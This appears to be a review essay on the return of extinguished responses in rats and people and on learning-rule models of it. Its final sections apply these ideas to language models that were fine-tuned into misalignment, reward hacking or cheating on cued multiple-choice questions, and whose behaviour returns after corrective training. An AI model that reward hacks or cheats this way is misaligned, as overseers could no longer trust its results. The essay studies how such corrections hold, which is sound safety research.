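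Extinguished operant behavior also returns. In *Renewal after the extinction of free operant behavior*, Bouton, Todd and colleagues (2011) trained rats to press a lever for food and then stopped the food. In the ABA design, rats pressed more than ten times as fast in the original chamber as in the extinction chamber. In the AAB design, they pressed only 67 percent faster in the new chamber, but all 16 rats did so. In a separate ABC experiment, 15 of 16 rats pressed more in the third chamber.

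The pattern of responses can return along with their rate. In *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats*, rats got food for pressing the middle lever in a row, and most of their other presses were on the levers next to it, forming a generalization gradient. Extinction made their choice of lever more variable. When the rats went back to the original context, the old gradient briefly returned.

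The three forms of renewal do not always differ in strength, and leaving the extinction context does not always bring back the extinguished response. *Conditional Control of Instrumental Avoidance by Context Following Extinction* found no difference in strength between ABA, ABC and AAB renewal in rats that had learned to avoid a shock. By contrast, *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding* found robust ABA renewal in rats trained with alcohol or sucrose, ABC renewal in only some of the rats, and no AAB renewal. The rats trained with alcohol even responded less in the new context.

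### Bouton's account of extinction

Bouton explains renewal by proposing that extinction adds to what an animal has learned:

1. Conditioning forms an excitatory association between the tone and the shock. It depends little on context, so the tone is frightening almost anywhere.
2. Extinction leaves this association in place and adds an inhibitory one between the same tone and shock.
3. The inhibitory association needs input from both the tone and the extinction context. Bouton compares this to an AND gate, an electronic component that gives an output only when both its inputs are on.
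4. In the extinction context, the two associations cancel out. Elsewhere, the inhibitory one is weak or inactive, and the fear returns.

The extinction context therefore acts as an occasion setter. Bouton, Westbrook and colleagues compare the extinguished tone to an ambiguous word, whose meaning depends on its context.

A calculation shows what each form of renewal requires. Let the original learning have a strength of 1 in the context where it took place and e in any other context. Let i be the share of the inhibition that carries over from the extinction context to another context. Suppose extinction continues until the response reaches zero.

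In the AAB design, extinction has to cancel the full strength of 1, so the response in a new context is e − i. In the other two designs, extinction happens where the original learning has a strength of only e, so the inhibition has to reach e. A share i of this inhibition carries over to the test, leaving a response of e − ei in a third context and 1 − ei in the original one. The table gives three invented examples.

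| Original learning that carries over (e) | Extinction that carries over (i) | ABA | ABC | AAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0 |

AAB renewal occurs only if the original learning carries over to a new setting better than extinction does. ABA and ABC renewal can occur without this asymmetry, so AAB renewal is the best evidence for it.

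The table also suggests why the forms differ so much in some experiments and so little in others. All three responses are similar when the original learning carries over well, but when it carries over badly, ABA renewal is large and AAB renewal disappears, much as in the rats trained with alcohol or sucrose. But it's easy to choose values of e and i to fit results that are already known. A better test measures e separately, by changing the context before extinction has had any effect. Bouton, Todd and colleagues have some evidence of this kind. Their rats pressed less during extinction if it took place in a new chamber, as expected if e is well below 1, and ABA renewal was much stronger than AAB renewal.

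### Simpler explanations

Bouton's account requires a special kind of association, and Nelson, Sanjuan and colleagues consider whether ordinary associations could explain the return of fear instead. Chamber A might become frightening and add to whatever fear of the tone is left. Or the rats might learn a separate association for the combination of the tone and chamber A, which extinction in B would leave intact. In either case, the rats should have shown less fear when they first heard the tone in B, but Bouton and King saw no such drop.

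Chamber B might instead have become a safety signal. The rats could then have felt safe in B while still fearing the tone. To check this, Bouton and King had also taught the rats to fear a light, and they extinguished that fear in B. If B had become a safety signal, fear of the light should have declined fastest in the rats whose fear of the tone had been extinguished there, but the groups did not differ measurably. This null result is weaker evidence than a positive result would be, because a small effect could have gone undetected.

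The safety explanation also fails to account for another of Bouton's findings. In a 1984 experiment, he partly extinguished fear of one signal and compared it with a second signal that produced the same low level of fear because it had only been weakly trained. Making the context frightening increased fear of the extinguished signal but not of the other. Two signals that produce the same response can therefore differ in how easily a change in the context strengthens it.

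For operant behavior, Bouton, Todd and colleagues suggest a different account, in which a rat may learn to withhold a particular response in a particular place without needing an inhibitory association between a signal and food. They also gave some rats many extra sessions in the training chamber with the lever withdrawn and no food. This should have weakened any direct association between the chamber and food, but ABA renewal was just as strong in these rats as in the others.

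### Renewal in people

Nelson, Sanjuan and colleagues ran experiments with people to rule out the simpler explanations. Participants played a video game in which they clicked a mouse to fire torpedoes at a spaceship, with different galaxies serving as the contexts. A colored sensor warned of an attack that would drain their power, so they learned to save power by clicking less when it appeared. After extinction in a second galaxy, participants again clicked less in response to the sensor when they returned to the first galaxy or, in another experiment, entered a third. The researchers also found no sign that the extinction galaxy had become a safety signal.

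Renewal also happens in treatment, although not after most changes of setting. *Renewal of challenging behavior in an intensive outpatient clinic* reports how often the behavior returned in 98 participants after a change of person, place or task. The prevalence of renewal was about 25 percent by one criterion and 40 percent by another. Renewal was somewhat more common after a change of task than after a change of person or place, but the difference was not statistically significant. Of the three changes, a new task may be the most similar to giving a language model a different kind of prompt.

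### Inhibition or learning that comes second

In 1993, Bouton offered two possible reasons why extinction depends more on context than the original learning does. Inhibition might depend on context by nature, or context might start to matter when a stimulus acquires a second meaning. Studying extinction alone can't show which is right, because extinction involves inhibition and is also learned second.

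Nelson, Lombas and Léon, in *Appetitive conditioning is not context specific when learned during extinction*, review experiments that separate the effect of learning being inhibitory from the effect of it coming second. If a light brings food by itself but not together with a tone, the tone becomes inhibitory without ever having signaled food. This inhibition carried over to a new chamber with no detectable loss. In another experiment, Nelson made a tone inhibitory first and then paired it with food. The rats learned to expect food, but they responded much less to the tone in a new chamber, while rats without the earlier inhibitory training showed no such loss. Excitatory learning can therefore depend on context too, if it comes second.

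In people, learning something second may not be enough to tie it to the setting where it was learned. Nelson and Callejas-Aguilera (2007) taught participants what happened when plant nurseries used certain products. For example, a product called "gold protector" might first lead to a bug infestation. If it later led to both bugs and weeds, participants expected both in a new nursery too. If it later led only to weeds, which conflicted with the first lesson, what they learned second depended strongly on the nursery where they had learned it.

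It is less clear why conflict has this effect. Rosas and Callejas-Aguilera proposed that conflict draws attention to the surroundings, so that everything learned there, even about unrelated cues, becomes tied to the context. They found this in people who learned which foods caused illness in various restaurants. The effect also spread to a separate task about garden products that the same people did afterward.

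Nelson, Lombas and Léon did not find the same effect in rats. They paired a tone with food, and for some of the rats, the same sessions also included extinction of a flashing light. On the attention account, these rats should have responded less to the tone in a new chamber than rats without the extinction, but they responded more.

The asymmetry also has exceptions. Bouton, Todd and colleagues found that lever pressing declined with a change of chamber before extinction had finished. This may be because no tone or light signals when to press, which leaves the chamber as one of the rat's main cues. The levers in the two chambers may also have felt different. People in the video game also responded somewhat less to the sensor when extinction began in another galaxy. In *Contextual Change After Fear Acquisition Affects Conditioned Responding and the Time Course*, changing the context between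 fear conditioning and extinction strongly affected people's responses. A change of context can therefore affect the original learning too, so renewal experiments need to measure that effect separately.

The two explanations lead to different predictions for language models. If inhibition depends on context, training that suppresses a behavior should carry over to new contexts less well than training that teaches one. If learning depends on context when it conflicts with earlier learning, harmful fine-tuning should also depend on context because it conflicts with the helpful behavior the model learned before, and so should later correction, which conflicts with the harmful fine-tuning. A researcher could test this by reversing the order in which models learn two conflicting behaviors and then measuring each behavior in new prompt formats. Neither explanation comes from a rule for changing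 weights, so a match would show only that the results are similar.

### Recovery with time, shock or retraining

In spontaneous recovery, an extinguished response returns after a delay. Bouton treats this as another kind of renewal, with time as part of the context. In experiments by Bouton and García-Gutiérrez, rats had extinction trials either 4 or 16 minutes apart and then a test 16 minutes after the last one. Only the rats with 4-minute spacing showed recovery, as if the 16-minute gap was a new context for them but a familiar one for the others.

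But when the spacing was 16 minutes and the test came after 4 minutes, the response did not return, although the interval was just as unfamiliar. A mismatch in time therefore can't fully explain why responses return. Other results do support a link between time and place. Bouton, Westbrook and colleagues report that a delay and a change of chamber together bring back more of a response than either does alone.

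An animal's internal state can also be part of the context. Rats that went through extinction while on tranquilizers became afraid of the signal again when Bouton and others tested them without the drug.

Reinstatement is the return of an extinguished response after the animal encounters the reinforcer alone. For example, a rat that has stopped fearing a tone may fear it again after a few shocks without the tone. Several experiments found no reinstatement if the shocks came in a chamber unrelated to the test. This suggests that the shocks make the rat afraid of the chamber where they occur, and that this fear brings back the fear of the tone. But *Reinstatement of fear to an extinguished conditioned stimulus* reports that fear also returned when rats were shocked in the extinction chamber and then tested in a different one. The rats may have associated the signal with the extinction chamber,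 so the signal reminded them of a place that was now dangerous.

Rapid reacquisition is the quick return of an extinguished response when the signal is again paired with the reinforcer. In *Behavioral and immunohistochemical characterization of rapid reconditioning following extinction of contextual fear*, rats first learned to fear a chamber and then had either 2 or 12 extinction sessions there. They relearned the fear quickly, and the amount of extinction made no difference. Earlier studies have found both rapid and slow reacquisition.

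Bouton's explanation is that recent trials are also part of the context. During the original training, a shocked trial usually followed other shocked trials, while extinction included no shocks. A new shocked trial therefore re-creates some of the training context. If so, including an occasional shocked trial during extinction should slow later relearning, because a recent shock would then belong to both contexts. Bouton and others found this effect in 2004, even though the extra shocks might seem likely to maintain the fear.

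### Attempts to prevent renewal

The simplest remedy, giving more extinction trials, often fails. Bouton and Swartzentruber (1989) still found ABA renewal of fear after 84 extinction trials. Bouton, Todd and colleagues compared 4 and 12 extinction sessions before testing for AAB renewal of lever pressing. The longer extinction reduced pressing overall but did not detectably shrink the increase in the new chamber.

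More extinction can prevent renewal in other conditions. Bouton, Todd and colleagues cite Tamai and Nakajima (2000), who found that AAB renewal of fear still occurred after 72 extinction trials but not after 112. ABA renewal was harder to prevent, perhaps because the animal returns to the place where the original learning was strongest.

Delaying extinction doesn't seem to prevent renewal either. *Robust renewal after extinction of remotely acquired Pavlovian conditioning* reports that renewal was still strong when a long interval separated conditioning from extinction.

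If renewal occurs because inhibition is tied to the extinction context, extinction in several contexts should reduce it, since a new place is more likely to share features with one of them. The evidence is mixed. Gunther, Denniston and Miller (1998) extinguished rats' fear in three contexts and found less renewal in a new context than after extinction in only one. But Bouton, García-Gutiérrez and others (2006) reported that extinction in multiple contexts "does not necessarily make extinction less vulnerable to relapse", in the words of their title. They also found that renewal tended to be stronger after more responding during extinction, which counts against the idea that an animal must respond a lot without reinforcement for extinction to last.

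A retrieval cue can help keep an extinguished response from returning by bringing part of the extinction context into the test. Brooks and Bouton presented a brief visual cue between extinction trials and again just before the test. This reduced spontaneous recovery, and a similar cue reduced ABA renewal in a later experiment. These results give some support to the idea that the two effects have a common cause. But the cue has to be present when the animal meets the old signal, so it helps only where someone can arrange that.

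Rewarding a different behavior during extinction has a similar limitation. Rats may stop pressing one lever while a second response brings food, then return to the first when the food for the second stops. Psychologists call this resurgence. Bouton, Todd and colleagues suggest that it may be a form of ABC renewal. The rats learn to press the first lever when the alternative is unavailable, stop pressing it while the alternative brings food, and then enter a third situation in which neither response brings food. If that is right, the available rewards are part of the extinction context, so changing them can bring back the first response even when the animal stays in the same chamber.

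## Learning rules that erase and learning rules that keep separate memories

Renewal seems to show that extinction can't be unlearning, because an erased response should not be able to return. Bouton's account therefore leaves the original association in place. Rajagopal and Polk (2024), in *A Neurally Constrained Computational Model of Context-Dependent Fear Extinction Recall and Relapse*, use the same idea in a mathematical model where extinction never changes the strength of the cue. They say the Rescorla–Wagner rule treats extinction as unlearning that does not depend on context.

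Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones (2022), in *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, dispute that description. The rule ignores context only if a researcher doesn't treat the chamber as a cue, and Rescorla and Wagner included it as one in 1972. When the chamber is a cue, error correction alone can produce renewal, even though it weakens the original association.

### How error correction produces renewal

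Suppose a tone has a strength of 1 after pairings with shock. A rat then hears it without shock in chamber B, whose strength starts at 0. The tone and the chamber are equally salient, and αβ is 0.2.

| Trials without shock | Tone | Chamber B | Fear of the tone in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.68 | −0.32 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.54 | −0.46 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.01 |

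On the first trial, the tone and chamber together predict a full shock and none comes, so each loses 0.2. The losses shrink as the total approaches 0, and learning stops with the tone at 0.5 and the chamber at −0.5, so the rat shows no fear in B. In another neutral chamber, nothing offsets the tone's remaining strength, so half the fear returns.

The same arithmetic explains why dozens of extra extinction trials can fail to prevent renewal. Once the total reaches 0, no error is left to learn from. Moving the rat to a new chamber brings back some fear and therefore some error. Extinction in a second neutral chamber would lower the tone's strength from 0.5 to 0.25, and a third would lower it to 0.125. Real chambers share features that stay inhibitory from one chamber to the next, so the benefit should be smaller in practice.

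The rule can also reproduce the differences between the forms of renewal. Suppose training leaves the tone at 0.8 and chamber A at 0.2. Extinction in B takes 0.4 from the tone, so the fear that returns is 0.6 in chamber A and 0.4 in a third chamber. Extinction in A takes 0.5 from the tone, because A adds to the error, so 0.3 returns in a new chamber (AAB renewal). AAB renewal was also the weakest form in simulations by Paskewitz and colleagues. But under this version of the rule, fear should drop from 1 to 0.8 when the rat first enters B, and Bouton and King saw no such drop.

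If two cues are extinguished separately in the same chamber with equal learning rates, the rule predicts that each cue ends at about 0.67 and the chamber at −0.67, so neither cue produces fear there by itself. The two together should still produce fear, because their combined strength is more than the chamber can cancel. Further extinction with both cues present should lower each to about 0.44. In 2006 Rescorla found that such joint trials did reduce spontaneous recovery. By the same reasoning, three cues should work better than two, but McConnell and others found that three gave less protection from renewal.

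Under the original rule, renewal would eventually disappear because of the time between trials, when the rat is in chamber B without the tone. During that time, the chamber's strength of −0.5 predicts less than no shock, so the absence of shock produces a positive error that pushes the chamber's strength back toward 0. The tone would then lose more strength on the next trial, and after enough trials and pauses, both strengths would end at 0. Paskewitz and colleagues prevent this by not letting a prediction fall below zero. Independent evidence supports this change, since Zimmer-Hart and Rescorla found in 1974 that presenting an inhibitory cue alone did not weaken it.

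### Where error correction falls short

In this model, the fear that returns in a neutral chamber is exactly as large as the inhibition that the extinction chamber has acquired. Strong renewal should go with strong inhibition, yet tests often fail to find inhibition in extinction chambers. Bouton and King's chamber B, for example, did not speed up the extinction of fear of a light. Polack, Laborda and Miller did find inhibition in 2012. Paskewitz and colleagues suggest that familiarity affects whether a test can detect inhibition, because animals learn more slowly about cues they have met often. In the model, however, a chamber that animals learn about slowly also takes a smaller share of the correction. If it were a third as salient as the tone, the tone's associative strength would fall to 0.25, and only a quarter of the fear could return.

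In 2000, Harris and others extinguished rats' fear of two cues, each in its own chamber, and then tested some of the rats with the chambers swapped. These rats showed more fear than rats tested with the original pairings. Inhibition by the chamber can't explain this difference, because both chambers should have been equally safe. Paskewitz and colleagues can reproduce it by adding a feature to their model for each combination of cue and chamber. With that addition, the model also predicts faster extinction after a change of chamber, but the evidence for this in rats is mixed.

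The Rescorla–Wagner rule cannot produce spontaneous recovery either. It changes strengths only on trials, so a rat that spends a month in its home cage should return with the same strengths. Paskewitz and colleagues add a process in which negative strengths fade with time while positive ones last. In a 1978 experiment by Hendersen, rats were as afraid of a danger signal after 35 days as after one day, but a safety signal had lost much of its power to calm them. If the negative strength that fades is attached to the extinction chamber, a delay should increase fear less when the test takes place elsewhere. Paskewitz and colleagues knew of no experiment that had tested this.

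Even with fading, the model can't explain why a cue extinguished earlier recovers more than one extinguished later in the same chamber, because the chamber's inhibition should suppress responding to both equally. Some of the inhibition probably belongs to the cues themselves, as it does in Bouton's account.

### Inferring a hidden cause

In latent-cause theories, the learner instead decides which of several hidden situations it is in and updates only what it knows about that situation. According to *The computational nature of memory modification*, an animal revises an old memory when it infers that the old cause is active again, and forms a new memory when no earlier cause predicts what it now observes.

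Gershman, Blei and Niv (2010), in *Context, Learning, and Extinction*, assume that one hidden cause produces everything on a trial, including the chamber, the cue and the shock. Before the learner observes the next trial, the probabilities are

P(old cause k) = N_k / (t + α) and P(new cause) = α / (t + α),

where t is the number of trials so far, N_k is how many of them the learner has attributed to cause k, and α is the weight it gives to a new cause. Common causes are likely to recur, but a new one is always possible.

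Suppose a rat has had ten trials with shock in chamber A, has attributed them all to one cause, and has an α of 1. On the next trial, the old cause has a prior probability of 10/11 and a new cause has 1/11. The rat has no prior expectations about what a cause produces, so a new cause is equally likely to bring shock or no shock, and chamber A or B. For the old cause, this amounts to adding one imaginary trial to the count for each outcome and each chamber. The old cause then brings no shock with probability 1/12, chamber A with 11/12 and chamber B with 1/12.

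The rat now has one trial without shock. The calculation leaves out the tone, which came on every trial.

| Chamber | Old cause | New cause | Probability of a new cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10/11 × 1/12 × 11/12 = 0.069 | 1/11 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.023 | 0.25 |
| B | 10/11 × 1/12 × 1/12 = 0.006 | 1/11 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.023 | 0.78 |

Including the tone lowers the two probabilities to 0.15 and 0.66, because the old cause predicts the tone better than a new one does. In either version, a missing shock in A mostly changes what the rat believes about the old cause, while in B the rat mostly starts a new record and leaves the old one unchanged.

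Renewal then depends on which record applies. Suppose the rat has attributed ten trials with shock in chamber A to one cause and ten without shock in chamber B to another, and allows for a third chamber, C. By the same method, it expects a shock with probability 0.84 in A, 0.16 in B and 0.50 in C.

Redish and others proposed a related theory in 2007. Their learner sorts experiences into states and creates a new state when events match none of the old ones, especially if outcomes keep falling short of its predictions. As Gershman and colleagues point out, each new state starts with a value of zero, so the theory predicts no fear in a new chamber, which contradicts ABC and AAB renewal. The theory also has trouble explaining latent inhibition, which is weaker if the chamber changes between early exposure to a cue and the later shocks. A new state would explain that effect, but the shocks exceed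 the animal's predictions instead of falling short of them.

Gershman and colleagues also use their theory to explain why renewal is absent in younger animals and in animals whose hippocampus was damaged before training. They suggest that these animals have a limited capacity to infer new causes. But Paskewitz and colleagues note that latent-cause models have trouble explaining blocking, which the Rescorla–Wagner rule explains easily.

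### Gradual extinction

If an abrupt change leads an animal to infer a new cause, a gradual change might let it revise the old one. Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2013), in *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*, tested this by giving rats some shocks during extinction. The rats first had three pairings of a tone with shock. The next day they heard the tone 24 times in the same chamber:

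- The standard group had no more shocks.
- The gradual group had shocks on trials 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, so they became rarer.
- The reverse group had shocks on trials 1, 6, 10, 13 and 15, so they became more frequent before stopping.

All groups had nine final trials without shock. In one experiment, with 15 or 16 rats per group, the main test came 30 days later. In the other, with 8 to 12 per group, the main test came after two shocks without the tone. The table shows the percentage of the tone's duration that rats spent freezing, a sign of fear.

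| Group | End of extinction | After 30 days | End of extinction, second experiment | After two shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24 | 28 | 13 | 54 |
| Gradual | 30 | 22 | 26 | 32 |
| Reverse | 27 | 34 | 23 | 56 |

The reverse group is the most informative comparison because it received as many shocks as the gradual group and its fear still returned. The effect after 30 days is small, with freezing in the standard group rising by only four percentage points, but the effect after the two shocks is much larger.

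A treatment can look worse the day after extinction and better a month later. Here, a test on the day after extinction would have favored the wrong treatment, because the standard group froze less than the other two that day. The original article reported that the groups did not differ significantly in how much freezing changed overnight. Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Corrigendum*, corrected an error in the analysis and found that they did, because freezing had risen in both groups that received shocks during extinction but not in the standard group.

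The original latent-cause model inspired this experiment but could not explain its result. In that model, the learner estimates the chance of shock from the proportion of trials with shock, whatever their order, so the gradual and reverse groups should have ended up alike. Song, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the effectiveness of fear extinction through latent-cause inference*, had to add four assumptions:

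- Causes that were active recently are more likely to be active now.
- Within each cause, the learner updates its expectation of shock with the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which gives recent trials more weight.
- Between sessions, the learner commits to the most probable explanation of the past and forgets its doubts.
- Animals tend to repeat what they did on the previous trial.

Song and colleagues' model ranks the treatments correctly but overestimates the drop in fear for the gradual and reverse groups. Because they chose the assumptions to fit these data, the fit is weaker evidence than the original prediction. The second assumption also adds error correction to a latent-cause model, so the two kinds of theory are compatible.

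Other experiments partly support the idea. In people, gradual extinction reduced the return of the startle response, but not of sweating or stated expectations of shock. In rats, Rescorla found that gradual extinction was less effective against reinstatement than standard extinction. Song and colleagues suggest that his reminder shocks were too weak to count as shocks.

Experimenters can lower the strength of the shocks instead of their frequency. *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain* reports that this reduced both spontaneous recovery and reinstatement in rats. Lowering the strength didn't help when the weaker shocks came in a jumbled order, when the strength dropped all at once, or when the weaker shocks were given in a different chamber or several days after the original training. These conditions should all make a new cause more plausible, so the results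 fit the theory well.

Paskewitz and colleagues can explain gradual extinction without latent causes. In one version of their model, animals pay more attention to the cues that predict best. Occasional shocks early in extinction keep attention on the tone, so the tone loses more strength and the chamber gains less inhibition. Later shocks don't have this effect, because the chamber has already become a safety signal. Both kinds of model, one that partly erases an old association and one that can keep it separate, therefore predict the basic result.

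### From the conditioning rule to deep networks

In machine learning, the Rescorla–Wagner rule goes by the name of the delta rule. The engineers Widrow and Hoff published it in 1960, and Sutton and Barto pointed out in 1981 that the two were the same. It is the gradient step that Braun derives for a linear model, one that adds up weighted features. If training on input x has an error e, the response to another input x′ changes by

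ηe(x · x′),

where η is the step size and x · x′ measures how much the two inputs overlap. An input that shares no features with x is unaffected.

The formula also shows how a network can lose an old skill. Suppose an old input has features 1 and 2, each with a weight of 0.5, so the response is 1. A new input has features 2 and 3 and should produce 0, but it produces 0.5 because feature 2 has a weight of 0.5 and feature 3 has a weight of 0. Training on the new input lowers both of its weights by 0.25. The new response is now 0, but the old response has fallen to 0.75, even though the network did not train on the old input. Catastrophic forgetting is a severe loss of this kind, in which a network trained only on a new task becomes much worse at an old one. Alternating the two inputs during training would avoid the loss here, because one set of weights can produce the correct response to both.

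Vafidis and Rangel (2024), in *Stimulus-to-stimulus learning in RNNs with cortical inductive biases*, describe such interference in a network that learned to predict outcomes from cues. Each unit responded to several stimuli, and learning one cue-outcome pair partly undid others. The number of trials needed rose exponentially with the number of pairs, and more similar stimuli took longer to learn. Yet the network relearned old associations faster than it learned new ones, so a lost response does not mean that training has removed every trace of it.

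In a linear model, forgetting and renewal have the same source. Corrective training weakens an unwanted response only through the features that the corrective examples contain. It can therefore damage a useful skill that shares those features and leave intact an unwanted response that depends on others, regardless of which the developer wanted to keep.

Deep networks change this picture because they learn their own features. In the formula for a small step, the overlap between inputs is replaced by the overlap between gradients, which changes as training alters the earlier layers. Two prompts that hardly affected each other at first may therefore affect each other more later, or the reverse. A deep network may also develop a feature for a combination, such as a certain kind of question in a certain format. It could then suppress a response in one context and leave it intact elsewhere, much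 like the AND gate in Bouton's account, although every weight still changes by gradient descent. We therefore can't predict whether corrective training will erase a response or only hide it just from knowing that a network learns from its errors.

Researchers could study this question with an experiment based on gradual extinction. They would train a behavior into several copies of a model, then correct it abruptly in one group and, in a second, by slowly lowering the share of examples that show it. A third group could receive the same examples as the second, but with the share rising before the examples of the behavior stop. If the behavior returned less after the gradual schedule, the result would resemble the one in rats, but it would not show that the network infers causes.

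### Extinction within a prompt

One kind of network does follow the Rescorla–Wagner rule exactly, though only while it reads a prompt. Attention is the part of a language model that lets it use earlier text. In linear attention, a layer stores this text as a table of associations, S, between keys, which work like cues, and values, which work like outcomes. A variant called DeltaNet updates the table with

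new S = S + βkᵀ(v − kS),

where k is the current key, v its value and β the learning rate. The term kS is what the table already predicts, so the part in brackets is the prediction error. In *Attention as Conditioning*, Qiao shows that this matches the Rescorla–Wagner rule term for term. Plain linear attention adds each new association without checking for an error.

When Qiao repeatedly presented a cue without its outcome, the DeltaNet rule lost 97 percent of the response and plain linear attention lost none. In small trained models with one layer, the losses were 96 percent for DeltaNet and 0 percent for linear attention. These models had been trained only to recall random pairs of cues and outcomes, so their training had not included extinction.

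DeltaNet's extinction also looked more like erasure than a rat's does. In a simulation of its learning rule, one new pairing after extinction produced only 1.06 times as much response to the old cue as to an entirely new one. An animal that had kept its old association would usually relearn faster than that.

Qiao then tested for spontaneous recovery by placing other items between extinction and the test. For a single table, Qiao proves that the response can't recover if the keys of those items don't overlap with the extinguished one. The proof doesn't cover every trained model, so Qiao also tested 60 trained models, with several types of attention, in 20 settings. When the results were averaged within each setting, the largest rise was 0.29 percent of the original response. The largest rise in any single model was 1.62 percent, but in that model the response to a cue that had never appeared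 also rose by 1.19 percent.

Without that comparison with an unused cue, and with tests at positions beyond those used in training, two-layer DeltaNet models had seemed to recover by 8.11 percent. A similar error could occur in tests of larger models, where a rise in an old response may reflect a general bias toward giving it.

The Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts the absence of recovery, but this result is limited evidence about fine-tuned language models. Some of the 60 models used rules that never extinguish a response, so they had nothing to recover. All had only one or two layers, and they learned within the prompt, not by changing their weights. Standard language models mostly use softmax attention, which matches no conditioning rule exactly.

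Qiao tested a delay but not a change of context, and the rule predicts different results for the two. If each key during extinction combined a cue with a background, the cue should end at 0.5 and the background at −0.5, as in the example with the tone and chamber B. Half the response should then return when the background changes. A DeltaNet model could therefore show renewal without spontaneous recovery.

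## When trained-out behavior returns in language models

Developers can fine-tune a finished model to remove an unwanted behavior. The behavior sometimes returns when only the prompt changes, which corresponds to renewal in animals. It can also return because later fine-tuning changes the weights, which is closer to reacquisition.

A developer can look for renewal by testing the finished model on more kinds of prompts, but these tests can't rule out the behavior returning after someone else fine-tunes the model.

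### From insecure code to chat and back

Dubiński and colleagues ran the experiment closest to ABA renewal. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on Betley's insecure code (context A) and then, in separate runs, on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 ordinary chats with harmless answers (context B). Afterward, they asked Betley's eight questions with and without the coding prompt.

After 10,000 chats, the models gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions. With the coding prompt, they gave misaligned answers about ten times as often, but still only 0.41 percent of the time.

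The exact ratio means little because it rests on very few answers. Three models gave 800 answers each, so 0.41 percent is about ten answers out of 2,400, and a rate ten times lower is about one. Dubiński and colleagues also give the rate without the prompt as 0.1 percent in one place and 0 percent in another.

The direction of the difference is better supported. After the correction, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 also gave more misaligned answers with the coding prompt than without it, and DeepSeek did so even after about 43,000 chats. The same happened with chats from a different dataset. Even a very low rate can matter in a widely used product. At 0.41 percent, a million prompts of this kind would produce about 4,100 misaligned answers.

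It is less clear that the correction itself depended on context. Misaligned answers were already more common in coding contexts before the correction, so some difference would remain even if the correction worked equally well in every context. The table compares the change on the log-odds scale.

| | Plain questions | Questions that evoke coding |
|---|---|---|
| After insecure code | 20% | 65% |
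| After 10,000 chats | 0.04 to 0.1% | 0.41% |
| Fall in log-odds | 5.5 to 6.4 | 6.1 |

By this measure, the chats reduced misalignment about as much in the coding context as on plain questions. In Bouton and King's experiment, by contrast, the rats were equally afraid of the tone in both chambers when extinction began, and a difference appeared only afterward. The calculation for GPT-4o is rough, because the 65 percent figure may come from a different coding prompt, but it provides no evidence that the correction was specific to chat.

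Dubiński and colleagues propose that harmful fine-tuning has an unconditional effect and a conditional one tied to cues such as code, and that corrective training reduces the unconditional effect without fully erasing the conditional one. Their mixed-data experiments fit this proposal better than the sequential experiment does, because models trained on mixed data still gave many misaligned answers under the coding prompt.

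The much lower rate in the sequential models might suggest that harmless chats work better after the insecure code than alongside it. The Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts a difference in this direction, because the tone keeps only half its strength when the background-alone trials come in a block at the end. But halving the strength would not explain a fall to 0.41 percent.

A fair comparison would also need equal amounts of data. The sequential models were trained on up to 10,000 chats after the insecure code, while Dubiński and colleagues describe the mixtures by their proportions, so a mixture that is four-fifths chat could contain far fewer than 10,000. Testing whether order matters would require training two groups of models on the same examples, mixed for one group and in sequence for the other.

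### Safety training on chat and misbehavior in agentic tasks

A correction carried over much less well in work at Anthropic. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied models that had learned to reward hack, or get a high score without properly doing the task, and had also become misaligned in other ways. According to Dubiński and colleagues, safety training on chat-like prompts then brought misalignment to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of the earlier misalignment remained in agentic tasks, where a model takes a series of actions toward a goal.

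The 70 percent figure is the highest from several tests, so it does not describe agentic tasks in general. Even so, much more of the misbehavior survived than in the corrected GPT-4o models. One reason may be that an agentic task, besides having a different format from a chat, can give the model tools and opportunities for harm that never arise in a conversation. The closest animal design is ABA if the agentic tests resemble the tasks in which the models learned to reward hack, and ABC if they do not.

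MacDiarmid and colleagues found that more varied safety training was effective. This resembles extinction in several contexts, which has had mixed results in rats. But the rats were tested in a chamber where no extinction had occurred. If the more varied safety data included agentic tasks, the training covered the context where the behavior had survived, which is like extinguishing the fear in the test chamber itself. To show that variety itself helps, researchers would have to test the model on a kind of task that the safety data left out.

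### Suppressing a behavior and training it back

In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model's weights change again after a correction. They first trained GPT-OSS-20B to cheat on multiple-choice questions. Most of the training questions came with a cue that pointed to a wrong option, such as a claim that a researcher at MIT had given that answer, and the model learned to choose it. Cues changed a correct answer to the planted wrong one on 26.1 percent of questions before this training and 70.3 percent after it.

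They then tried to remove the cheating with 1,000 new questions that also contained misleading cues. Because the old cue was present and now went with a different answer, this resembles counterconditioning more than the chats in the sequential experiment do. The methods included:

- Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers with honest reasoning.
- Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers and penalized the planted ones.
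- PEARL, a form of reinforcement learning that also makes the model continue from partway through saved examples of cheating, and rewards it for ending with the correct answer.
- Supervised recovery, which uses the same partial examples but supplies the rest of the answer.

The table shows how often the model followed the misleading cue after each method, and again after further training on either the original cheating examples or unrelated reasoning problems.

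| Method | After suppression | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples | After 6,000 unrelated examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| Supervised recovery | 8.4% | 9.5% | 35.4% | not reported |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

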